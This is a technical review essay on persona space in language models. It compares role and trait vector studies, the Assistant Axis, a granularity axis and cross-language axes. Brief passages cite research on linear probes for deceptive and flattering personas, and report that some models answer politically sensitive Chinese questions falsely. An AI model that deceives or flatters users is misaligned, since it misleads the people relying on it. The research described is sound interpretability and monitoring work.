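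The chat figure therefore doesn't measure how few directions roles use, and it is not exactly the share of chat variation due to persona. Most of these replies probably came from a model in its default character, so persona varied less than it does across prompted roles such as pirate and ghost. A change of topic could also move the hidden state along the same directions without changing the character. The figure also depends on how many components it includes. The "components of persona space" could mean the full set of several hundred, which would capture some of almost any variation by chance, or only the 4 to 19 that reach the threshold.

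### Traits instead of roles

A role combines many characteristics, so Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 single traits, such as dramatic or acerbic, using a method from Runjin Chen and others' research on persona vectors. Each trait has five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. For impoliteness, the first might ask for harsh replies and the second for respectful ones. The trait vector is the mean hidden state under the positive prompts minus the mean under the negative prompts. A judge scored how strongly each reply showed the trait on a 100-point scale, and the researchers kept a trait if at least ten pairs of replies differed by 50 points or more.

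Almost every trait passed, giving 239 vectors in Gemma and 240 in each of the other models. The 70% counts were 4 for Gemma, 4 for Qwen and 7 for Llama, so two of the three models needed far fewer components for traits than for roles. Traits may be less varied than roles. The list also contains near-opposites, such as calm and temperamental, whose vectors should point in opposite directions along one line and so need only one component between them. The subtraction can also lower the count by reducing noise relative to the trait's effect. If the negative prompt moves the model as far as the positive one but in the opposite direction, the difference between them is twice the shift from either prompt alone. This quadruples the variance due to the trait but only doubles the variance due to sampling error.

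*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) took a longer list of traits from an online quiz rather than from a language model. In the quiz, 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each end of a scale, the researchers picked the five characters with the most extreme ratings and told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to be each one, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". As each character, the model described what it would do in ten everyday scenarios, three times each, giving 150 replies per end. After a judge model removed replies that did not clearly show the trait, the researchers averaged the layer 20 hidden states over the reply tokens for each end and subtracted one average from the other.

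Adding the character names to the trait word raised the number of scales with enough usable replies from 255 to 385 of 402. Without the names, the model often did not act out the harmful end of a morally loaded scale, and that end produced too few usable replies on 18 of 54 such scales. With the names, none of the 54 failed. A count based only on the traits a safety-trained model readily displays may therefore miss some of the more unpleasant directions.

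The first component of the 385 vectors holds 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Geng and colleagues report a participation ratio of 5.16, but it takes 21 components to capture 90% of the variance. The first two components contribute about 94% of the sum of squared shares that determines the participation ratio, so the ratio depends very little on how the other 41% of the variance is distributed.

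Geng and colleagues don't use a 70% threshold, but their figures show that reaching it takes between 4 and 9 components. The first two components hold 59% and the third adds less than 10 points, so at least four are needed. Components 3 to 21 together hold at least 31%, in decreasing order, so the first seven of them hold at least 11%, which makes nine components enough. This range is close to the 4 to 7 that Lu and colleagues found for traits, despite the different model and prompts.

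The direction of each scale is arbitrary. The vector for warm to cold could equally run from cold to warm, which would reverse its sign and shift the mean of the vectors. In this dataset the mean is only 6.8% as long as a typical vector, so centring the data by subtracting the mean hardly affects the result. If every scale had pointed towards its pleasant end, the mean would probably have been much longer, and centring would have removed part of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant traits.

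### Eight reasoning personas

The lowest published values come from the smallest set, the eight personas in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines them to track how a model moves between ways of thinking as it works through a problem. They are based on Alan Schoenfeld's theory of mathematical problem-solving and include a planner, an explorer, a verifier and an arbiter who commits to an answer. Each persona's vector is the mean hidden state under prompts that encourage the persona ("Respond like a strategic planner") minus the mean under prompts that discourage it ("Do not plan or outline").

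The reported effective ranks range from 1.85 to 3.74 across four models. The formula uses squared singular values, so this is the participation ratio, not the entropy rank. It has no centring step, so the highest possible value is 8; with centring, it would be 7.

The missing step matters a lot here. For *K* vectors of equal length, the uncentred participation ratio depends only on how closely the vectors align with one another:

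$$PR = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\overline{\cos^2}}$$

where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine over all pairs. Suppose the eight personas have nothing in common except one component that the method adds to all of them, and that this component gives every pair a cosine of 0.5. The participation ratio would then be 8/(1 + 7 × 0.25), or 2.9. Centring would remove the common component and leave seven equal directions, for a ratio of 7.

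Such a common component is plausible because each vector contrasts an instruction to do something with an instruction not to. It would also roughly fit the numbers. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the absolute cosine between two personas averages 0.48 and the reported rank is 2.83. But a common component can't be the whole explanation, because the alignment varies from pair to pair. Averaged over the four models, the absolute cosine is 0.75 for the solver and verifier, who may well do similar things, but only 0.18 for the interpreter and planner. Herrmann and colleagues warn that using one prompt template for all the vectors can lower the rank, and they leave open whether the low values reflect the structure of reasoning, overlap between the chosen roles, or the prompts.

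Differences between their models are also hard to interpret. The layer choices come from an earlier search and range from layer 0 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to layer 31 in the Llama-based model, so the four ranks may differ because the layers are at different depths.

### The counts side by side

| Study | Prompts | Vectors | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 275 roles, 5 prompts each | 448 | Gemma 2 27B | Threshold count at 70% | 4 |
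| | | 463 | Qwen 3 32B | Threshold count at 70% | 8 |
| | | 377 | Llama 3.3 70B | Threshold count at 70% | 19 |
| Lu and colleagues | 240 traits, 5 prompt pairs each | 239 | Gemma 2 27B | Threshold count at 70% | 4 |
| | | 240 | Qwen 3 32B | Threshold count at 70% | 4 |
| | | 240 | Llama 3.3 70B | Threshold count at 70% | 7 |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 trait scales, 5 characters at each end | 385 | Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct | PC1 and PC2 shares | 37% and 22% |
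| | | | | Participation ratio | 5.16 |
| | | | | Threshold count at 90% | 21 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 8 reasoning personas, encouraged and discouraged | 8 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Participation ratio, uncentred | 3.74 |
| | | 8 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Participation ratio, uncentred | 2.83 |
| | | 8 | Phi-4-reasoning | Participation ratio, uncentred | 2.68 |
| | | 8 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Participation ratio, uncentred | 1.85 |

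The values in the last column can't be ranked directly because the maximum depends on how many personas or traits were compared. Five effective directions among 385 trait scales indicate much stronger sharing than three among eight personas, which could span at most eight directions.

### From few dimensions to a structured space

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the role counts to address which things are the minds, if language models have minds at all. A mind could be the whole model, or the model as it runs in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, which they define as stable profiles of dispositions that can be recognized across contexts. On one view, a mind is the stretch of a conversation during which a persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from one persona to another contains two minds. On the other, a mind is the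 machinery in the model that produces a given persona wherever it appears.

Both proposals need personas to be more than an endless catalogue of characters. A single dimension could not capture how characters differ, but if the differences filled as many dimensions as the residual stream has, no concise set of features would organize them. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the counts of 4, 8 and 19 fall between these extremes, and that the apparent catalogue is largely "surface variation on a handful of dimensions". A character could then be specified by its position along a few directions. They also connect the small number of dimensions to interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well. A framework based on personas can predict behaviour well only if it is simple enough to use, and a small persona space would help make it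 so.

They call the evidence promising but limited because it came from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. Geng and colleagues have since added a second study with their trait scales, using a different model and an independent list.

Beckmann and Butlin overstate the contrast by comparing Gemma's 4 components with the thousands of dimensions in its hidden states. The fair comparison is with the 447 components possible, and 4 is still low. A more serious problem is that these 4 components leave out 30% of the variance. Two roles could have nearly the same position in the four dimensions and still differ outside them in ways that may affect behaviour.

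Beckmann and Butlin distinguish roles from personas. They suggest that a model told to play Charles Darwin may adopt only a shallow role on top of its usual assistant persona, with its sense of what is true largely unchanged. Lu and colleagues' vectors all come from prompted roles, so their low dimensionality is direct evidence about roles and supports claims about personas only if personas vary along the same directions. Low dimensionality also can't establish that the space divides into distinct regions, since a smooth continuum and a set of tight clusters can have the same spectrum. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and treat the existence of regions as a separate hypothesis with its own evidence.

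### Could the method itself produce a low count?

A sceptic could reply that any set of prompts would look low-dimensional after such treatment, because the prompts share a template and the replies share their questions, and the researchers then average most of the variation away. The three parts of this objection have different force. To see why, split the hidden state for role *r* and question *q* into parts:

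$$h_{rq} = \mu + a_r + b_q + c_{rq} + \varepsilon_{rq}$$

Here $\mu$ is shared across all roles and questions, $a_r$ is the consistent effect of the role, $b_q$ is the effect of the question, $c_{rq}$ is the additional effect specific to that role and question together, and $\varepsilon_{rq}$ is variation between replies.

Centring removes any fixed effect of the template, because that effect is part of $\mu$. The fixed effect therefore can't influence the counts of Lu and colleagues, but it can influence the uncentred ranks of the eight reasoning personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* controls for it particularly well, because it centres its vectors and puts every persona into the same sentence, "You are roleplaying as the following persona", followed by the description. The template could still have an effect that varies by role. If prompts of this form switch on a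 general role-playing mode, more strongly for a ghost than for an accountant, then the strength of that mode becomes a large separate axis that centring won't remove.

Every role gets the same questions, so $b_q$ is identical across roles and also cancels. This rightly lowers the count, because differences in topic should not count as differences in character. In practice the cancellation is imperfect, because the judge rejects different replies for different roles and so leaves each role with a slightly different set of questions.

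Averaging has the most serious effect. It shrinks $\varepsilon_{rq}$, which corrects an upward bias, but it also averages out $c_{rq}$, a real part of what a role instruction does. A chemist and a historian may have similar views on people who take credit for others' work but respond very differently to a question about a chemical reaction. The published counts describe only $a_r$, on questions chosen to reveal attitude and manner. Roles could occupy a much larger space across all possible questions.

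Geng and colleagues computed separate vectors for the same trait from different pairs of characters. These vectors had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors of different traits. If each vector is the sum of a trait part and an unrelated part specific to the characters, about 40% of its squared length comes from the character part. Averaging five pairs would reduce that to roughly 12%.

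None of this shows that the low counts are artefacts, and two results give reason to doubt it. Lu and colleagues used the same roles, questions and averaging in all three models and got counts from 4 to 19, so the design alone does not determine the count. Geng and colleagues compared their vectors with the original human ratings of fictional characters. Traits that go together in those ratings tend to have similar vectors, with a correlation of 0.765 over all pairs of traits and 0.708 after excluding pairs within groups of near-synonyms. It is not obvious how a template could produce that pattern.

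However, Geng and colleagues chose the character names using the same human ratings, so traits that people see as similar often share some characters. Only 877 characters fill the 3,850 places, an average of more than four places each. This overlap could both raise the match with human ratings and lower the dimensionality. The researchers checked the first possibility on 220 traits that worked both with and without names. The correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without, so much of the agreement does not depend on the names.

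Directions that reflected only how the prompts were constructed should also be of little use on other text. When Geng and colleagues applied their trait vectors to quotations from 256 characters they had not used in the prompts, the resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) applied Lu and colleagues' method to 16 personas, mostly either deceptive or honest, and to another 11 for flattery and its opposite. In each set, PC1 separated the two groups and also worked to some extent as a detector on ten unrelated datasets. The directions for the eight reasoning personas predicted whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than eight random directions did.

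A direct test would compare persona prompts with a suitable control. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent the software tools they can call, finds that the tool vectors need fewer components than random points to reach 90% of their variance. This is a weak baseline, because almost any averages of real text would be more concentrated than random points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison. It finds a small set of persona directions that are common to four unrelated domains and lie mostly outside matching sets of directions for style and topic, so the persona directions are not just differences in style. But we could call the dimensionality of persona prompts unusually low only if style and topic prompts needed more directions under the same procedure.

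Controls of this kind cannot make up for a narrow list of prompts. Mahadik and Skapars chose personas from two opposing groups, so a large component separating the groups was likely from the start. They leave open whether the clusters they see are real states of the model or result from how they built the axis. Lu and colleagues suspect that their list misses some dimensions of persona, but take the low counts as a sign that they captured important ones. The counts can support that only for differences the list contains, because a dimension on which all 275 roles were the same would add nothing to the variance and so would not raise the count.

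## Is there one dominant axis, and does it run from assistant to character?

A handful of components separates most roles. In their January 2026 preprint, Lu and colleagues describe the leading one as an "Assistant Axis", which tracks how far a model is operating as its default assistant. This description fits the roles in all three of their main models but not in at least one other model. Researchers who used other lists of roles found different leading components, including one that runs from worried parents to central bank governors.

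### Where the default assistant sits

To locate the default assistant, Lu and colleagues had each model answer the same 240 questions four times with a system prompt such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt. They computed the principal components from the role vectors alone and then projected the average default state onto them, so the default did not influence the components. On PC1, the distance from the default to the nearer end of the range covered by the roles was 0.03 of that range. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50, where 0.50 is the middle.

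If the default were just another role and roles were spread evenly along PC1, it would land this close to an end about 6% of the time. If the roughly 400 role vectors were normally distributed instead, the chance would be about 0.5%. The default also lies at the expected end, among the evaluators and consultants.

The three models also agree about PC1. A role's loading on a component is the cosine between the role vector and that component, and one can correlate the loadings of all the roles in one model with those in another. Lu and colleagues did this for roles and for their 240 traits:

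| Component | Correlations for roles | Correlations for traits |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 for every pair | above 0.81 for every pair |
| PC2 | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma | 0.86 for Qwen and Llama, above 0.70 with Gemma |
| PC3 | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near 0 with Gemma | 0.91 for Qwen and Llama, above 0.72 with Gemma |

Among roles, PC1 is the only one of the three components that all the models share. Among traits, PC1 stands out much less, since PC3 matches better between Qwen and Llama than PC1 does between some pairs of models. The trait PC1 does fit an assistant-to-character axis, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

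The high agreement between the three models rules out PC1 being an accident of one network. It is weaker evidence that PC1 doesn't depend on the list of roles, because all three models received the same roles and questions. In a small independent project, *Persona Explorer*, Demir (2026) replaced the raw hidden states with the features of a sparse autoencoder and again found assistant-like roles at one end of PC1 and heavy role-play at the other.

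### Assistant or professional?

Even where the geometry is clear, the interpretation of PC1 is open to question. It seems closer to a measure of how much a character resembles the assistant in manner. The near end holds evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The far end holds the ghost, the hermit and the wraith in Llama, and the bohemian, the wanderer and the trickster in Qwen. A model that plays a human consultant, without mentioning that it is an AI, is as much in character as one that plays a ghost, so PC1 can't simply measure whether the model is playing a character.

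Experiments on pre-trained models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, fit that reading. According to Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a plain-language account of the research, the axis in these models is already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Lu and colleagues conclude that it mostly comes from helpful human characters and acquires associations such as being an AI in post-training. "From sober professional to theatrical outsider" would describe PC1 about as well as "from assistant to character". Prompts for a flippant or mystical AI would help to test which description is better. Such an AI should stay near the default if the axis tracks AI identity, and move away from it if the axis tracks manner.

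### When a mean difference matches a first component

The Assistant Axis is the contrast vector between the default state and the average fully played role. It is distinct from PC1, but the cosine between them is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer.

The two directions need not coincide, and a simple model shows when they do. Write the vector for role *r* as

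$$x_r = x_0 + s_r\,c + u_r$$

Here $x_0$ is the default state and $c$ is a direction of length one that all the roles have in common. The number $s_r$ is how far role *r* moves along it, and $u_r$ is the role's own movement at right angles to $c$. Subtracting the average role from the default gives the Assistant Axis:

$$x_0 - \bar{x} = -(\bar{s}\,c + \bar{u})$$

Principal component analysis works with deviations from the average role instead:

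$$x_r - \bar{x} = (s_r - \bar{s})\,c + (u_r - \bar{u})$$

If the amount $s_r$ is unrelated to the role's own movement, the covariance matrix is $\mathrm{Var}(s)\,cc^{\top} + S_u$, where $S_u$ is the covariance of the roles' own movements. PC1 is then the common direction $c$ if $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is larger than the variance of these movements in every direction. The Assistant Axis points along $c$ if the mean of these movements, $\bar{u}$, is close to zero.

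The contrast vector depends on how far roles move on average, while PC1 depends on how much that movement varies between roles. If every role moved 10 units along $c$, the contrast vector would be 10 units long, but PC1 would have no component along $c$ because there would be no variance in that direction. If half the roles moved 10 units one way along $c$ and half moved 10 units the other way, the variance along $c$ would be large, but the contrast vector would have no component along it.

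In practice, the mean and the spread often rise together. If the default is at one end, all the amounts have the same sign. For example, amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.9. A list of roles that includes both consultants and leviathans is likely to produce such a spread, and the same direction can then rank first in both analyses.

A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so up to half of the squared length of the Assistant Axis may lie outside PC1. If PC1 is the common direction, the cosine equals $\bar{s}/\sqrt{\bar{s}^2 + |\bar{u}|^2}$, which is 0.71 when $\bar{u}$ is as long as the average movement along $c$. Some of the part outside PC1 could be a fixed effect of playing any character. Principal component analysis would not detect such an effect, however large, because centring removes it.

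The cosine of 0.71 should be compared with how well a single role, picked from the same cloud, would line up with PC1. Random directions are the wrong baseline because they are nearly perpendicular in so large a space, which makes 0.71 look overwhelming. On average, the share of a role's squared length along PC1 equals PC1's share of the variance. Suppose PC1 holds 30% of the variance, the rest is spread thinly over many components, and the projections are roughly normal. About one role in eight would then have an absolute cosine of 0.71 or more with PC1. The cosine is modest evidence on its own, and the default's position at the edge of the range is stronger evidence.

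### Partial role-play in the sample

The principal components, unlike the contrast vector, are also computed from the partial role-play vectors, and many roles have both a full and a partial vector. The partial vectors presumably lie closer to the default, so the sample contains variation in $s_r$ unrelated to the choice of roles.

Adding partial versions of roles can change PC1 even when the roles themselves stay the same. Suppose every role, when fully played, moves 10 units along the common direction, and the movements specific to each role have a variance of at most 4 in any one direction. The common direction then has no variance, so PC1 is some other direction. If we then add a partial version of every role that moves only 5 units, half the vectors are at 10 and half at 5. The common direction now has a variance of 6.25, which is more than 4, so it becomes PC1.

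It is hard to tell how much of the published PC1 comes from the split between full and partial versions of the roles. PC1 has different kinds of role at each end, with bards at one and consultants at the other, which suggests that it reflects more than this split. However, Lu and colleagues observed that models usually still identify as an AI when they adopt roles near the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, so the kind of role and the degree of role-play are confounded. The trait analysis is better evidence against an artefact, because it uses a single vector per trait and still yields a PC1 with a similar theme. Repeating the role analysis with only the full versions would show how much of PC1 depends on the split.

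### A model in which PC1 is not the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues found an exception while steering pre-trained models. In Llama 3.1 70B, unlike Llama 3.3 70B, PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from other roles, and the default state did not project to one end. The two models belong to the same family and have the same size, so PC1 can fail to match the Assistant Axis even between similar models.

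In the model above, some other difference between roles may have had more variance than $s_r$. That would change PC1 without removing the gap between the default and the average role. Lu and colleagues recommend using the contrast vector when repeating their work in another language model, because PC1 may not have the same meaning there.

### From worried parents to central banks

A different list can displace the Assistant Axis as well. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, assembled 75 social roles at five levels, with 15 roles at each:

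| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Individual | worried parent |
| Group or community | community organizer |
| Organization | hospital administrator |
| Institution | central bank governor |
| Nation or larger | World Bank president |

They wrote five prompt templates and reused Lu and colleagues' 240 questions, which gave 90,000 in-character replies per model, plus 1,200 from the default assistant. For each role, they averaged the hidden states over the reply tokens into a single vector, without separating full from partial role-play. They then subtracted the mean of the 30 roles in the lowest two levels from the mean of the 30 roles in the highest two. The result is their Granularity Axis, which is computed without the organizations in the middle.

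In Qwen3-8B, PC1 explains 52.6% of the variance among the 75 roles and has a cosine similarity of 0.972 with the Granularity Axis. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures are 42.5% and 0.960. In both models, the average projection rises with each level, although institutions and nations are very close together.

In this set of roles, one direction clearly dominates, but it does not run from assistant to character. The cosine between this direction, the Granularity Axis, and the Assistant Axis is only 0.23 in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama. The default assistant isn't at either end of the Granularity Axis. It lies near the organizations in Qwen, and between the organizations and the institutions in Llama.

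Some of PC1's dominance may come from the prompts, because three of the five templates name the role's level. Any effect of naming the level adds variance between levels, which could raise PC1's share. The ordering doesn't depend on the label, though, since it holds under each template separately, including the two that omit the level.

The levels also differ in more than scale. Many of the individuals are in distress, such as the anxious patient, the grieving widow and the tenant facing eviction, while the highest levels are full of officials with formal titles. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that scale is correlated with authority, institutional vocabulary, abstraction and time horizon. When they varied emotion and formality separately from scale, an effect of scale remained. A language model helped write the list of roles, but five people who saw only the role descriptions agreed with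 the original level for 66 of the 75 roles and moved the other nine up by one level. With the revised labels, the cosine with PC1 rises slightly in both models.

### Removal and shuffling

Qin and colleagues also removed each axis in turn and tested the other. With the Assistant Axis removed, the granularity direction still orders the roles by level (rank correlations of 0.948 in Qwen and 0.953 in Llama) and still aligns with PC1 (0.940 and 0.896). With the Granularity Axis removed, the Assistant Axis does not order the roles by level and has almost no alignment with PC1.

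Much of granularity's apparent advantage follows from the angles between the directions. The squared cosine between the two axes is only 0.05 in Qwen and 0.12 in Llama, so removing one leaves most of the other intact. The Granularity Axis also almost coincides with PC1, so any direction orthogonal to it has a cosine of at most about 0.23 with PC1 in Qwen and 0.28 in Llama. There was also no reason to expect the Assistant Axis to rank roles by social scale.

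The Granularity Axis accounts for 50.2% of the variance in Qwen and 39.8% in Llama. After removing it, the largest remaining component accounts for 12.8% of the original variance in Qwen and 12.1% in Llama. The axis therefore explains three to four times as much variance as the next component, but about half or more of the variance lies outside it.

To test whether the levels matter, Qin and colleagues shuffled the level labels among the roles 20,000 times and rebuilt the contrast each time. Only about one shuffle in 1,000 matched the real contrast's cosine with PC1. The test is demanding because PC1 accounts for around half of the variance in Qwen, so even a contrast between two random groups of roles would typically have a cosine near 0.6 with it.

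The rank correlation between a role's level and its position on the axis is 0.95 in both models, but it did not pass the shuffle test. In Qwen, 13% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as high, and in Llama, 7% did. The contrast uses the labels of 60 of the 75 roles. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the difference between the means of any two groups of 30 will separate those groups well, so a high correlation is almost automatic.

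The organizations are a fairer test because they don't enter the contrast. Their average falls well inside the gap between the two groups, which rarely happened in the shuffles (*p* = 0.02 in Qwen and 0.005 in Llama). The gap between institutions and nations is small, and nearly a third of the shuffles produced one at least as large. When the researchers kept some roles out of the construction, the rank correlation was still 0.93, though the level averages in Qwen were no longer in perfect order. These results support a broad direction from individual to institution, but they are weaker evidence for five distinct levels.

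### Honest and deceptive personas

Mahadik and Skapars used much narrower lists to look for deception and flattery in Llama 3.2-3B. One list contrasts deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, with honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Its questions are about what to leave out, such as whether to mention past warnings when handing over a project. The other list contrasts flattering personas, such as a yes-man, with blunt ones, such as a critic. Its questions invite agreement, for example by asking the model to confirm that a colleague's criticism came from jealousy.

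On PC1, which separates the two groups in each list, the harmless personas form the tighter cluster, and the default assistant lies near them.

A spin doctor and an archivist are both office professionals, so an axis from sober to theatrical would probably not place them far apart. Yet the default again lies towards one end of PC1, so that position is not enough to show that PC1 runs from assistant to character. The default will lie towards an end whenever the roles differ mainly in a trait that the assistant has a lot or very little of, such as honesty. On social scale the assistant is somewhere in the middle, and in Qin and colleagues' data the default lies in the middle.

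### How the list decides which attribute leads

Suppose a model represents only two attributes of a role, in perpendicular directions. A theatrical role lies 4 units from a sober one, and a role that speaks for an institution lies 3 units from one that speaks for a single person. If a fraction *f* of the roles has an attribute that moves the hidden state by *L* units, the variance along that direction is

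$$L^2 f(1-f)$$

This is largest when half the list has the attribute and zero when all the roles have it or none do. Let the default assistant be sober and halfway between person and institution. Three lists that combine the attributes independently then give three different pictures of the same model:

| List | Theatrical roles | Institutional roles | Variances | PC1 | Default on PC1 | Cosine of Assistant Axis and PC1 |
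|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 50% | 10% | 4.00 and 0.81 | theatricality, 83% | at one end | 0.86 |
| Social roles | 5% | 50% | 0.76 and 2.25 | social scale, 75% | in the middle | 0 |
| Even mix | 50% | 50% | 4.00 and 2.25 | theatricality, 64% | at one end | 1 |

The list of characters produces the pattern that Lu and colleagues found, and the list of social roles produces roughly the pattern that Qin and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, but the choice of list could explain the different results on its own.

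If the attributes are correlated in the list, PC1 is a blend of them. In the even mix, a correlation of −0.5 between theatrical and institutional would tilt PC1 30 degrees away from pure theatricality and raise its share of the variance to 78%. Real lists are likely to have this kind of correlation, because few people write prompts for roles that are both theatrical and institutional. Blending also makes components hard to name, since an obvious label may describe only part of the blend.

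The main attribute in one list may also appear in another as a lesser component. Lu and colleagues' PC2 in Qwen and Llama runs from hives to teenagers. It may partly be the same contrast between collective and individual that dominates Qin and colleagues' roles, but showing this would require comparing the two directions within one model.

### The axis in 31 languages

All these lists were in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages, mainly in Qwen3-32B, in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They randomly selected 30 of Lu and colleagues' roles and 50 of the questions, and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate them. Each axis is the difference between two means in the same language, so any constant effect of the language on the hidden states cancels out.

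The cosine between each language's axis and the English axis ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averages 0.743 over the 30 other languages. Axes from two independent runs have a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Sampling error multiplies the cosine between the English and Swahili axes by the square root of the product of these two values, which is 0.927. Correcting for this raises the Swahili figure only to 0.41, so noise accounts for very little of the gap.

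The similarity to English is higher for languages with more available text, which Yoo and colleagues measure by share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The average cosine is 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1 to 1%, and 0.577 for those with less. The rank correlation between similarity and share of pages is 0.77 in Qwen, 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B, and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B.

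Several simpler explanations account for at most part of this. The model played roles fully in 82% of replies in the best-supported languages but only 38% in the least supported, which leaves fewer replies to average, but the correlation is unchanged when all replies are used. The model also splits rare languages into more and shorter tokens. This explains some of the difference in direction, but a language's share of the web still predicts the difference after controlling for the splitting. Poor translation into languages such as Swahili could still contribute, because nobody who speaks the languages checked the translations.

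Chinese is an exception. It has one of the largest shares of web pages, but its axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English axis and an average of 0.51 with those of the other 29 languages. The average among those 29 is 0.785. The Chinese axis is also the longest, so the default and the roles are further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may have an extra component related to following rules, since related models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely.

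The axes still seem to have related meanings. Yoo and colleagues matched each axis with the words it makes the model more likely to write, and the first match was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. The assistant end is tied to similar content in most languages, but the direction is partly specific to each language. An axis with a cosine of 0.743 to the English axis has 55% of its squared length along it, and for Swahili the figure is 14%. These results concern the contrast vector and don't show what PC1 would be in each language, but they do mean that a single English direction would measure "assistant" incompletely in a multilingual model, and that a persona space built from English prompts probably has too few dimensions to cover all the languages.

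### What "dominant" can mean

In principal component analysis, the dominant direction is the one with the most variance in a particular set of vectors, so it depends on both the model and the list of roles. PC1 is dominant in this sense for Qin and colleagues' roles and for Lu and colleagues' roles, but neither result gives a ranking of directions that holds for role prompts in general.

A general ranking of components would need a defined population of prompts. The system prompts that developers actually write are one candidate. Most of them probably ask for a helpful assistant with a particular job and some restrictions, and very few ask for a character such as a ghost. The leading component across these prompts might have more to do with tone, format or subject than with the difference between an assistant and a character. A researcher mapping everything a model can portray would choose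 a much wider range of prompts and could find a different leading component in the same model.

The contrast vector avoids part of the problem because it doesn't have to be the direction of greatest variance. It depends on the average of the roles, which changes less than PC1 when the list changes moderately. Yoo and colleagues computed an English axis from 30 random roles and 50 questions, and it has a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis, which uses the full lists. When they built a similar contrast from only five roles from the far end of the axis, the cosine was 0.831. Both tests use roles from the original 275, so they don't cover a list with a different emphasis, such as Qin and colleagues' social roles.

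The contrast vector supports the narrower claim that a direction separates a model's default state from its average state in character. The study's wording has moved towards this claim. In the preprint's abstract, Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis the leading component of persona space. In the abstract of the ICML version, they say only that they find such an axis in the models' activation space and that it captures how far a model is in its default mode.

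## Do the directions reflect the instruction or the text written under it?

Lu et al. and Qin et al. built their axes from hidden states averaged over the model's own replies. Those replies are written in role, so the average for a pirate would differ from the average for a tax consultant even if the instruction changed only the model's choice of words. The few directions that separate roles could reflect character, or vocabulary and style, or a mixture.

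Let $h(r, y)$ be the average hidden state over a reply *y* when the prompt assigns role *r*. The difference between a pirate *p* and a consultant *c*, each with its own reply, splits into two parts:

$$h(p, y_p) - h(c, y_c) = \big[h(p, y_p) - h(c, y_p)\big] + \big[h(c, y_p) - h(c, y_c)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the instruction while keeping the pirate's text, and the second is the effect of changing the text while keeping the consultant's instruction. The published role spectra describe the sum of the two. Writing like a pirate is a large part of playing one, so the second bracket partly measures the role itself. But if it accounted for nearly all of the shift, monitoring hidden states would provide little information that isn't already in the reply.

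### What each position records

A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the choice of position determines what can enter the vector.

| Position | What the state can reflect | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the role prompt | the instruction | how the model encodes the role before any question |
| Last token before the reply | the instruction and the question | the state from which the reply starts |
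| Mean over the model's own reply | the instruction, the question and the words written | the role in action, with both sources mixed |
| Mean over a fixed reply | the instruction, the question and identical words | what the instruction adds to the processing of the same text |

The hidden state just before the reply already contains a good deal of information about what the model will write. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* includes an experiment with models trained to answer in capital letters under a prompt that asked for them. Similarity to the training state, measured at the last prompt token, predicted which later prompts would make the models use capitals again, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 in two models. Similarity between the prompts' texts gave correlations of −0.24 and −0.19. The models had not written anything at that point,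 so their own text can't explain the result. *Many Are My Names* (2026) also cites evidence that the last position before the reply, a newline in Gemma's chat format, predicts the emotion a model goes on to express.

However, the role affects the reply through more than this one state. *As X, Do Y* (2026) tested 24 combinations of eight personas and three tasks, and checked the first 80 tokens of each reply for signs of the persona. These signs appeared in 16 replies with the full prompt, in 15 after the persona's contribution was removed from the last prompt token at layer 14, and in only one when the prompt lacked the persona's description. The model apparently keeps retrieving the persona from the prompt through attention as it writes the reply. A spectrum measured at the last prompt token therefore describes only that point, and the directions in use fifty tokens later may differ.

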